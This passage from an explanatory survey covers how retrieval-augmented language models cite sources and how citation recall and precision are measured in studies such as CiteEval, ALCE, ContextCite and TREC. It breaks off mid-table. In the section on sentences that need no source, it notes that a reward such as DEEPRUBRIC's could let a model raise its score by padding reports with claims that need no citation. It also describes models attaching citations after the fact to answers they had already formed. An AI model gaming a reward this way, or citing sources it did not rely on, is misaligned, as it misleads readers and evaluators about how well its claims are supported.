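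Flagging too many sentences for checking usually does less harm than flagging too few. Checking "Here is what I found." takes time and money, but the reader need not see the result. The check does harm if the system then attaches a loosely related source or warns that the sentence has no support.

A classifier trained on human citations makes mistakes that reflect the habits of the people who wrote the training text. One trained on scientific papers will tend to miss facts that specialists take for granted, though newcomers are the readers most likely to need a source for them. One trained on Wikipedia may respond to a word such as "claimed" and miss an equally doubtful sentence that has no such word. More training data of the same kind won't correct this, because it will reflect the same habits.

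## Where did each statement come from, and does that settle whether to cite it?

Classifiers and filters judge a sentence mainly by its content. Another approach is to ask where the sentence came from, and to cite the retrieved documents only for statements that came from them. This seems sensible, because a web page can't be the source of a greeting or of a fact the model already knew. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, use this rule to decide which statements to leave out when they score an answer's citations. They distinguish four origins:

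| Origin | Example | Cite the documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Newton's first law establishes the concept of inertia | Yes |
| The user's question | "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion" | No |
| Earlier statements in the answer | "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" | No |
| Parametric knowledge | The molecular formula of phenol, when the documents give only its molar mass | No |

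The third origin also covers remarks such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents." The fourth includes phrases that only connect parts of the text, such as a line introducing a list of years.

In a chat, a statement can also come from an earlier turn, which is a fifth origin. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that combine retrieved text with the earlier dialogue to write a response. Suppose the user in the Eiffel Tower conversation next asks how much taller the tower is than the Statue of Liberty. The reply would reuse the 330 metres, but the new search might return only pages about the statue. A system that checked only those pages would mistake the height for parametric knowledge. It should instead cite P1 again, because P1 supported the height one turn earlier.

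### What the annotators counted

Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers to 300 questions from four 2024 models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Each model received ten passages per question. Three annotators independently labeled the origin of every sentence, and the majority label was final. They traced 87.0% of sentences to the retrieved documents, 0.6% to the question, 9.3% to earlier statements and 3.1% to parametric knowledge. Their agreement was almost perfect (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.980).

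The low share for parametric knowledge partly reflects the set-up. The prompt instructed the models to use only the passages and to say when these held no answer. The annotators also counted a sentence as retrieved if the passages supported any part of it, so the 3.1% includes only sentences with no support in the passages.

More importantly, the annotators couldn't see how the models had produced their answers, so they judged each sentence's origin by what supported it. If a model had learned a fact in training and a passage happened to confirm it, the sentence counted as retrieved. The high agreement therefore shows that people can agree on which text supports a sentence, but not that they can tell what led the model to write it.

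GPT-4o predicted fairly well whether a statement's citations should be judged. Its F1 of 0.957 is the average of 0.990 for statements from the documents and 0.923 for the rest. About 9% of the statements it exempted should have been judged. One of its main errors was confusing parametric knowledge with retrieved text. That distinction matters most here, and it is harder to make than recognising a repeated question.

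In the Eiffel Tower answer, S1 comes from the question and S2 from the documents. S3, on the capital of France, is parametric. S5, the offer of more help, is probably parametric too, because that category includes remarks that make no real claim. The rule leaves S3 and S5 uncited, although only S3 could be false.

### A cited title and an uncited answer

Where a statement came from does explain the mistake in Wallat and colleagues' example, an answer about *The Choice*. The user had supplied the title, yet the answer cites three documents for it. Those citations give the reader nothing to check, and they can distort the answer's score because common measures average over all its citations.

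A system can catch this mistake only if it assigns origins to units smaller than a sentence. The whole answer is one sentence, and Xu and colleagues' scheme would label all of it "retrieved" if a document supported any part.

The uncited "three months" is harder to judge. The rule requires a citation if a document gives that figure, but not if it came from the model's training, which would leave the one fact the user asked for without a source. The reader would see the same text whether omitting the citation was correct or a mistake.

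### Removing passages to see what changes

Comparing an answer with the documents can show what supports it but not what caused it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for causes. If a passage led the model to write a statement, removing the passage should make that statement less likely. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
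2. Remove a random selection of sources and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same statement, keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Convert each probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Unlike a probability, this number has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit a formula that adds one weight for each source left in. A penalty called the Lasso pushes most weights to zero, and the weights that remain are the attribution scores.

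In one example, Llama 3 8B used a 98-sentence Wikipedia article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. With only 32 random removals, the method traced the answer mainly to two of those sentences. So few removals can be enough because most statements depend on little of the text. On a set of questions from search users, 95% of statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

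The Antarctic answer also shows that a sentence can lead a model to make a statement without supporting it. According to the article, monthly average temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model answered that temperatures in January range from −26 °C to −3 °C. An entailment model should find no support for this answer, but ContextCite points to the article's sentence because the answer was a garbled version of it. A link to that sentence would reveal the mistake to readers who followed it, but might increase trust in the answer among readers who only saw the link.

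Removing several sources at once helps when two of them contain the same fact, as P1 and P2 do. Suppose the model gives the tower's height with a probability of 0.99 when it has both passages, 0.98 with either one alone and 0.60 with neither. Removing either one alone lowers the result by only 0.7 on the scale from step 3, which would suggest that neither matters much. A linear formula fitted to all four cases, without the penalty, gives each passage a weight of about 2.1.

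But the model may know the height so well that it would state the height with a probability of 0.97 even without either passage. The weights then drop to about 0.6, and with the penalty the method might attribute the height to no passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend this result for facts that a model learned in training. The missing attribution is a bad reason to leave out the citation, though, because P1 still confirms the height and the user wants to check it.

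The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the remaining text again for each removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead uses the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the earlier text as it writes, to predict the effects of removal.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

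Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model already has an answer and then finds a document to match.

They tested for it in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase supports nothing, so the model should not have cited the altered document for it. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

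Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but that figure is for documents they had altered, not for the model's ordinary citations. Some of the relevant documents may already have supported the added phrase, and the experiment didn't have the model answer again without it for comparison. The low figure for random documents suggests that a matching phrase is seldom enough by itself to make the model cite a document.

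*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal workings that lead Llama 3.1 8B to cite a source. The model answered simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket after its answer.

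The question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model apparently marks a name in the question when the document also contains that name, and this mark later affects whether it cites. Its internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the process that determines whether a model cites can be partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

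However, a model could do well on their test just by matching names, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document about Uganda that didn't name the capital would better test whether the model checks for more than the country's name. They also studied only one small model and didn't trace how it produces its answers, so we don't know how much answering and citing overlap.

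### Do models name the sources they relied on?

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that models cite with those that affect their answers. Their method adds up the attention that each passage, image, or second of audio or video receives in the model's later layers as it writes its answer, which requires no extra runs. To check the results, they replaced the parts the method selected with blank content and measured how much less likely the model's own answer became, compared with blanking the same number of random parts.

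For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, blanking the traced parts had 3.1 times as much effect as blanking the cited parts for audio, 1.7 times as much for documents, and about the same effect for video. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 just repeated the example span from the instructions.

This result varies by model. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited document passages and seconds of video mattered more than the traced ones, and only the cited audio mattered less. Tracing worked poorly on that model's document answers, and the parts it found had only about a quarter of the effect of those found by removal. A model's own citations are therefore unreliable evidence of what it used, but tracing its attention is not always better.

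The passages that influence a model are evidently not always the ones a person would choose as evidence, so even a perfect list of causes might not be the best list of citations. Yan and colleagues also compared several rankings of document passages with the evidence that people had marked, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the passages that ContextCite ranked highest had the largest effect on the answer, but its ranking scored only 0.74. Ranking passages by similarity in meaning to the answer scored 0.76, although the top passages had a much smaller effect. Ranking by attention scored 0.83.

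### Sources in everyday chatbot answers

Commercial chatbots don't always keep to what they retrieve. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to models from the same four companies. They split answers into atomic facts and had a language model check whether the retrieved pages supported each one:

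- The citations immediately after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims.
- Search results that the answer never cited supported another 14% to 53% on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- Nothing retrieved supported at least 15% to 20% of claims.

Citations elsewhere in the answer supported many of the rest. The ranges cover different platforms and both parts of the study, so they don't add up to 100%.

The case for citing by origin is clearest for the uncited search results, because the system already has a page that supports the claim and only needs to show it. In the donated conversations, Grok's searches returned about 41 pages per prompt, but its answers cited an average of 0.7.

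A language model with web search then rated the claims' accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the donated conversations.

| Platform | Supported by the citation after the claim | Supported by another citation | Supported by an uncited search result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
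| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims without support had the lowest average accuracy on every platform, but the estimate for Claude is too imprecise to be sure of a difference (95% interval 2.51 to 4.20). Claims from uncited search results were almost as accurate as cited ones, so accuracy is associated with having support, whether or not the reader sees a citation.

Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims come from parametric knowledge, but some probably have other causes. If a model misreads a page, as Llama did with the Antarctic temperatures, the resulting claim is also unsupported, and such errors alone would lower the group's average rating. The ratings therefore show that missing support is a warning sign, but they don't measure how accurate a model's parametric knowledge is.

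The checks on support are also somewhat uncertain. The language model matched the majority of three annotators on 93% of 30 examples, but the annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time. Their agreement was little better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Claims with nothing to cite

These findings strengthen the main objection to citing by origin. A claim from the model's parametric knowledge has no document to cite, so citing by origin exempts it, yet it may be the claim that most needs checking.

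The exemption can also raise an answer's score without making the answer better supported. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch is more intelligent and can direct traffic. A retrieved passage supports the part about the hub, but none supports the part about the switch. They argue that this sentence can't earn the top rating, because the reader can't verify all of it and the citation may make the unsupported half look credible. But if the model had put the claim about the switch in a separate sentence, that sentence would be exempt and the one about the hub could get full marks, even though the claim about the switch would still be unsupported.

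Xu and colleagues could reply that they are judging the choice of citations, and that no retrieved passage would have supported the claim about the switch. This is a fair way to score a model's citations, but it doesn't settle what a chat system should do about the claim. The system has three options.

One option is to label the claim as unsourced. Xu and colleagues had annotators mark such facts with a citation numbered 0, and they suggest that a system could show readers a symbol or a few words instead. In the sentence about hubs and switches, the citation could follow the first half and the label could follow the second. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave out the citation. Leaving it out is less helpful because readers can't tell why it is missing.

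A label doesn't tell the reader whether the claim is true, and the system first has to recognise which claims need one. This can fail, as it did when GPT-4o confused parametric statements with retrieved ones. Labelling every unsourced fact would also bring back the clutter, since few readers need a warning that the system has no source for Paris being the capital of France.

The system could instead search for support after writing the claim. Any citation it adds this way is unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because the claim came first. This hardly matters to someone who can judge whether the cited page supports the claim, but it matters more to a developer tracing the cause of an error, or to a patient who can't follow a medical paper and assumes that the system relied on it.

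A search for support based on a false claim may find a page that repeats the mistake, so the system should also look for contradicting evidence. Searching doesn't always make answers more accurate, either. Amani and colleagues compared each model's answers with search on and off, using the prompts on which that model had searched when given the option. With search, GPT-5.3's average accuracy rating rose from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29.

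The last option is to remove the claim. This suits S3, which the user didn't ask for and wouldn't miss. But removing every unsupported claim would also remove many true ones. DeepSeek's unsupported claims averaged 3.92 out of 5 for accuracy, not far below its supported ones.

Removing the unsourced figure of 3 metres per storey from S4 would also do harm, because the system couldn't answer the second half of the user's question without it. The system would do better to search for a typical storey height and, if it finds none, label the figure as its own assumption.

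## How are missing and redundant citations measured?

Researchers usually measure missing citations with citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and redundant citations with citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their statements. They disagree about which statements to count and what a citation has to contribute. Depending on these choices, the recall of the Eiffel Tower answer can be anything from 0.1 to 1.

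### The measures in the 2023 audit

In the audit by Liu and colleagues, human annotators set aside the few sentences that the strict rule exempts. For each remaining sentence, they decided whether its citations, taken together, fully supported it:

recall = fully supported statements / statements that need verification

They then judged each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support:

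precision = (*f* + *h*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of citations in the answer and *f* is the number that fully support their statement. The number *h* covers citations that only partially support their statement, where the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. Liu and colleagues included these so that a system wouldn't lose marks for combining sources, as when a sentence names two health benefits of cycling and cites a different page for each.

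The Eiffel Tower answer scores as follows:

1. S1 restates the question and S5 offers more help, so both drop out. S2, S3 and S4 remain.
2. P1, P2 and P3 together fully support S2. S3 and S4 have no citations. Recall is 1/3.
3. P1 and P2 support the height, and P3 supports the date. None of them supports all of S2, but together they do, so *f* is 0, *h* is 3 and *n* is 3. Precision is 3/3.

Precision is perfect even though P2 only repeats P1.

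### ALCE's automatic version

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both measures for their benchmark, ALCE, by replacing the annotators with an entailment model. A statement's recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over all its sentences, including greetings and questions. Gao and colleagues included these because they found that almost every sentence a model wrote was informative and needed a citation.

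For precision, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if both of these are true:

- (a) The cited passage doesn't entail the statement by itself.
- (b) The statement's other citations still entail it without this one.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average precision of its citations.

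In the Eiffel Tower answer, only S2 has a recall of 1, so recall is 1/5. The three citations then go through the test for irrelevance:

1. P1 doesn't give the date, so it can't support S2 alone. Without it, P2 and P3 still support S2. P1 is irrelevant.
2. P2 is irrelevant for the same reason, since P1 and P3 support S2 without it.
3. P3 doesn't give the height, so it can't support S2 alone either. But without it, nothing supports the date. P3 counts.

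Precision is 1/3. ALCE treats P1 and P2 as dispensable, although removing both would leave the height without a source. Removing only one would raise precision to 2/2.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They did not want to require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may welcome several for something like medical advice. ALCE allows a duplicate source if it supports the whole sentence by itself, but penalises one that supports only part of it. If S2 gave only the height, for example, P1 and P2 would each support it alone, and both would count.

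Gao and colleagues found that ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. ALCE flagged about three-quarters of the citations that people considered irrelevant, but people accepted a third of the citations it flagged, so deleting every flagged citation would remove many useful ones.

An answer can also score high on both measures without being good. Gao and colleagues copied the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source. This answer scored 99.4% for both recall and precision, but it was far less fluent and contained fewer of the correct answers than ChatGPT's.

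### A more lenient version

Other researchers thought that ALCE penalised answers too heavily for sentences that need no citation and for extra citations. In 2024 they proposed a version that changes both measures. For recall, it drops an uncited sentence if no retrieved passage supports it:

recall = fully supported statements / (cited statements + uncited statements that a passage supports)

For precision, it widens the definition of a relevant citation. One wider definition counts a citation as relevant if some selection of the other citations doesn't support the statement on its own but does when this citation is added.

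None of the three passages supports S1, S3, S4 or S5, so those four are excluded. S2 has full support, so recall is 1/1. P3 alone doesn't support S2, but P3 with P1 does, so P1 counts. P2 counts for the same reason, and P3 counts because it turns P1's partial support into full support, so precision is 3/3.

The table adds F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

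| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.50 |
| ALCE | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Lenient version | 1/1 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

The lenient recall depends on the entailment model's output for S4. If the model classified P1 as supporting "about 110 storeys", S4 would count as a statement with a missing citation, and recall would fall to 1/2.

### False claims and duplicate sources

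Suppose the system replaces S3 with "Lyon is the capital of France." None of the scores in the table changes. S3 already counted as unsupported for Liu and colleagues and for ALCE. The lenient version excludes the false claim because no passage supports it, so recall stays at 1.

Under the lenient version, a false claim can even score higher than a true one. If S3 were "Builders finished the tower before 1900", P3 would support it, so the sentence would count as missing a citation and recall would fall to 1/2. If the system replaced that sentence with "The Romans built the tower", recall would return to 1.

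CiteEval exempts parametric knowledge, so it would also ignore the false claim about Lyon. Both rules are fair ways to score how well a system cites the passages it has. However, the lenient recall is less likely to penalise an uncited claim when the claim fits the retrieved passages poorly, so a developer who uses it needs a separate check for unsupported claims.

These measures also miss redundant citations more often than the word "precision" suggests. If a sentence gives only the tower's height and cites both P1 and P2, all three versions give it full marks. The result for S2 would change if the system also cited a single passage that gives both the height and the date. Liu and colleagues would then no longer count P1, P2 or P3, because one source supports the whole sentence, and precision would fall from 3/3 to 1/4. Their measure penalises redundancy only when one source supports the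 whole sentence by itself and the others don't.

### Full marks for sentences that need no source

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested citing from long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge. A cited statement gets a recall of 1 if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. An uncited statement gets 1 if it is an opening, a transition, a summary (such as an "In summary" remark) or reasoning from earlier parts of the answer, and 0 otherwise. For precision, a citation counts if it supports at least part of its statement.

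In the Eiffel Tower answer, S1 is an opening and S4 reasons from the height, so both would probably score 1. S2 is fully supported and scores 1, while S3 scores 0. S5 doesn't clearly fit any exempt type, so it could score 0 or 1. Recall is therefore 3/5 or 4/5, although only one sentence has a source.

The effect grows with the amount of filler. Suppose an answer has *c* statements that need a source and *k* that don't, and its citations fully support a share *s* of the first group. The next table shows recall under three rules, with two examples where *c* is 4 and *s* is one half.

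| Treatment of the *k* statements | Recall | With 1 such statement | With 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as ALCE does | *sc* / (*c* + *k*) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leave them out | *s* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Give them full marks | (*sc* + *k*) / (*c* + *k*) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In every case, half the claims lack support. Under the third rule, a system can raise its score by adding transitions and summaries. ALCE's rule lowers the score of a system that writes a polite opening. Only excluding such statements from the calculation keeps them from affecting recall.

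Some metrics still give full marks to uncited claims that need no source, including in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward for training models to write research reports by reinforcement learning. Every uncited claim gets a precision of 1, because it introduces no irrelevant citation. Its recall is 1 if the judge decides it needs no source and 0 otherwise, so its combined score is also 1 or 0. If the reward averages these scores, a model can raise its reward by padding its report with claims that need no source, unless another part of the reward discourages this.

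### Counting only the first citation

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of evaluations of search systems. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), human judges had too many citations to read, so they read only the first one for each sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) score each judged citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations judged, and recall is the total divided by the number of sentences.

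For S2, a judge would read only P1, which gives the height but not the date. The answer's precision is 0.5/1, or 0.5, and its recall is 0.5/5, or 0.1. S2 gets only half credit although its citations fully support it, and the duplicate P2 has no effect. Thakur and colleagues write that precision penalises overcitation, but it can't when judges never see the second and third citations. If every sentence has a citation, recall and precision are identical.

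*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the following year's evaluation kept the same method for multi-sentence queries. The evaluation used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, as the automatic judge.

Support judgments in the 2024 evaluation also depended heavily on the judge. On 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage, GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same support level, out of three, only 56% of the time. People found no support in 35% of pairs, against 18% for GPT-4o. The people weren't necessarily right, since an independent judge re-examining 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, though agreement was low in both cases (Cohen's kappas of 0.27 and 0.07). Averages were more dependable, and GPT-4o ranked the competing systems in much the same order as people did.

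### Listing the edits a citation needs

In CiteEval, Xu and colleagues had annotators list the changes that would improve the citations for each statement that came from the retrieved passages, and then rate the original citations from 1 to 5. The annotators could compare the cited passages with all the others the system had retrieved. Entailment-based recall doesn't include this comparison, so a film script that supports a point about physics gets a full score even if the search also found a textbook.

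The table shows how often the annotators chose each action. "Keep" means that a citation needed no change.

| Action | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | | 67.8% |
| Delete | The citation is irrelevant and could mislead | 6.9% |
| Delete | Another source would be more helpful | 1.3% |
| Delete | Other citations already give enough support | 4.5% |
| Add | Part or all of the statement lacks evidence | 11.3% |
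| Add | This source is better than one already cited | 1.4% |
| Add | Another source would make the answer more credible | 6.7% |

Missing evidence was two and a half times as common as redundancy, probably in part because the models were instructed to use at most three citations per sentence.

Annotators also asked for an extra source to add credibility more often than they removed a redundant one. It isn't obvious how they distinguished a useful extra source from a redundant one. In S2, P2 adds no new information, so one annotator could delete it as redundant and another could value it as independent confirmation of the height. CiteEval leaves this decision to the annotator.

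A rating of 5 means that a statement is fully supported, with no missing or unnecessary citations, and a 1 means that it has no support or only misleading citations. S2 would probably get a 4, which allows for one slightly unnecessary citation. Annotators gave 62.0% of statements a 5 and 10.3% a 1. Their agreement was fairly good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774).

Xu and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of edit lowers a rating. They fitted the formula

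rating = *b* + the sum of *d*<sub>*k*</sub> × *n*<sub>*k*</sub> / *n*,

where *n* is the number of edits for the statement, *n*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of kind *k*, and *d*<sub>*k*</sub> is the effect of that kind. The constant *b* is the starting point. Needed additions lowered ratings more than needed deletions did, so by this measure a missing citation is worse than a surplus one.

That result is plausible, but it follows partly from the rating instructions. Annotators had to list their edits before rating and base the rating on them. They were to give the lowest rating only to statements without valid support, most of which need an added citation. Ratings from readers without such instructions would be better evidence of what bothers readers.

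### Does the edit-based score match people better?

To automate CiteEval, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to select which statements to judge, propose edits and rate the citations. They combined its direct ratings with ratings from the formula. On 1,000 answers, the combined score for each statement correlated with the human ratings at 0.731, compared with 0.409 for the entailment-based recall that ALCE uses.

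Only part of this improvement comes from the edits. ALCE's measure runs on an older, smaller model. Xu and colleagues also tested Zhang and colleagues' recall measure, which uses GPT-4o as CiteEval does, and found a correlation of 0.607. Its stronger model, partial marks and exemption for filler therefore account for about 60% of the gap between 0.409 and 0.731. CiteEval's automatic score also had an advantage because it followed the same rating instructions as the annotators.

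Much of the remaining success seems to come from handling uncited sentences. When Xu and colleagues excluded all uncited statements, the correlation fell to 0.469 for CiteEval and 0.227 for entailment-based recall. Judging the quality of existing citations evidently remains difficult.

Precision matched people's overall ratings of answers especially poorly. In ALCE's version, the correlation with those ratings was 0.170 for precision and 0.223 for recall. In Zhang and colleagues' version, it was −0.043 for precision and 0.526 for recall. Combining the two into an F1 score lowered the correlation in Zhang and colleagues' version to 0.118, so reporting only F1 may hide the more informative recall score.

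### What the early audits found

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to four search engines in early 2023. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%, but the engines differed considerably:

| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
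| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's very low recall lowers the average, which is 65.0% for the other three. Open-ended essay questions were harder than most for all four, with an average recall of 44.3%, perhaps because no web page answers them directly.

Across the four engines, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the highest precision but seemed the least useful, while the engine with the worst citations seemed the most useful. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question, so scoring engines on precision alone would reward this behaviour.

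ALCE's tests from the same year had similar results. When given five passages, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on factual questions with several possible answers, but only 51.1% on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4's recall on the forum questions was 44.0% with five passages and 48.5% with twenty.

### Longer answers and changed rankings

Xu and colleagues compared twelve models, mostly from 2024, using two scores. The "full" score penalizes uncited statements that came from the retrieved passages. The "cited" score ignores all uncited statements, because people using a commercial search engine may see only the cited sources.

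| Model | Full score | Cited score | Statements per answer | Statements without citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.909 | 0.926 | 1.9 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.898 | 0.949 | 2.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.863 | 0.940 | 1.8 | 25% |
| LongCite-9B | 0.564 | 0.843 | 8.9 | 44% |
| LongCite-8B | 0.559 | 0.846 | 8.7 | 45% |

GPT-4o ranked first when uncited statements were ignored, but Llama 3 70B overtook it when they counted. The difference at the top was small, but whether uncited statements counted mattered far more for the two LongCite models, which Zhang and colleagues had trained specifically to cite.

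Answers with more statements also left a larger share of them uncited, with a correlation of 0.679 across combinations of model and dataset. The three models that wrote more than eight statements per answer don't explain this pattern on their own, because the published averages for the other nine still have a correlation of about 0.72. The paper lists 95% of the statements from one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, as uncited, yet counting those statements lowers its score only from 0.722 to 0.663. Either almost none of them needed a citation or the 95% is a misprint.

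This correlation doesn't prove that length causes missing citations, because models that write longer answers may be worse at citing for other reasons. A better test would have the same model answer the same questions at different lengths.

The LongCite models had scored much better on their designers' measure. On long documents, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 72.0 for LongCite-8B and 65.6 for GPT-4o, the reverse of CiteEval's ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that giving full marks to statements that need no citation inflated the scores of long answers.

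That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The LongCite models also trail GPT-4o on the cited score, which excludes uncited statements. The large gap between their full and cited scores comes from statements that needed citations but lacked them, which should also have counted as failures under Zhang and colleagues' rule. The tasks differed too, since the LongCite models were trained for long documents and CiteEval supplied ten short passages.

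### Measuring citations in research reports

Evaluators have the same disagreements about newer systems that write whole reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a claim needs full support to count towards recall, but a citation that gives partial support counts towards precision. Other benchmarks also count a report's citations, so reports with more citations score higher. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that duplicated or low-quality sources can raise this count, and that a report with eight citations can never score above eight.

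In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a test of programs that write surveys of research, one program averaged 0.307 citations per sentence and had a recall of 0.503. Another averaged 0.287 but had a recall of 0.630, because it matched sources to claims more accurately.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller et al., 2026) tests 14 models, and its main measure is closest to precision. A judge model checks a claim against one cited page and passes the pair only if the page supports the claim's facts. The table shows some of the results.

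| Model | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |

In both pairs of successive models tested, the newer model supported its claims less well than the older one. Three open models had a more basic problem, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of questions.

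Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools, mainly to search. Support fell sharply as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of the cited pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers conclude that too much information makes models worse at matching facts to sources.

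The way they score citations could explain some of the decline. Because the judge checks one page at a time, it rejects any claim that needs two pages to support it. S2 would score 0/3, since none of its three sources supports both the height and the date, whereas Liu and colleagues would give it 3/3. *A Tale of Two Graphs* makes the same objection to another benchmark that judges citations one by one. If models combine more sources as they search more, their scores will fall even when the sources jointly support the claims.

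The samples may also be small. The researchers report using 130 questions, but the models' success rates include 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%. No whole number of successes out of 130 gives these percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do. The scores at two tool calls could reflect counts as low as 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. The individual percentages are therefore less certain than they look, though GPT-5.4's decline is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

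The 74.5% that Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 isn't comparable with the 39% to 77% for the leading models in 2026. The 2023 study counted partial support when several sources together supported the whole claim, used human judges and tested shorter answers. These results therefore don't show that citations have become worse since then.

The 2026 study also doesn't measure missing citations, because a passage with no citations never enters the score. Without a measure of recall, we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.5 did best because it chose its sources carefully or because it left its more doubtful claims uncited.

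## What do readers want cited, and do models agree with them?

In most studies that measure missing citations, researchers or their annotators decide which statements need a source. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada instead showed 402 crowd workers pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation.

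The sentences came from eight groups, based on tags that editors attach to flawed text. One group was medical claims without a source. The others had vague wording, doubtful claims, one-sided claims, jargon, unclear writing, missing details such as who or when, or errors copied from a source. Each pair combined sentences from two groups. After dropping pairs that contained something other than a sentence, the researchers were left with 2,596, with one worker's choice for each.

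Medical sentences won 63% of their comparisons on average, ranging from 57% against jargon to 76% against vague sentences. The other groups averaged between 44% and 52%. Ando and Harada also interpret smaller differences. For example, vague sentences beat those with missing details 57% of the time, which they take as a sign that readers put clarity first. But each combination of groups has only about 93 pairs, so a win rate between 40% and 60% could easily be chance, and all 21 combinations without medical text fall in that range.

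### Tags, numbers and names

Eleven models then judged the same pairs. The table shows how often some of these models agreed with the workers and how often they chose certain kinds of sentence. Choosing at random would give about 50% in every column.

| Who chose | Agreement with people | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Contains a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
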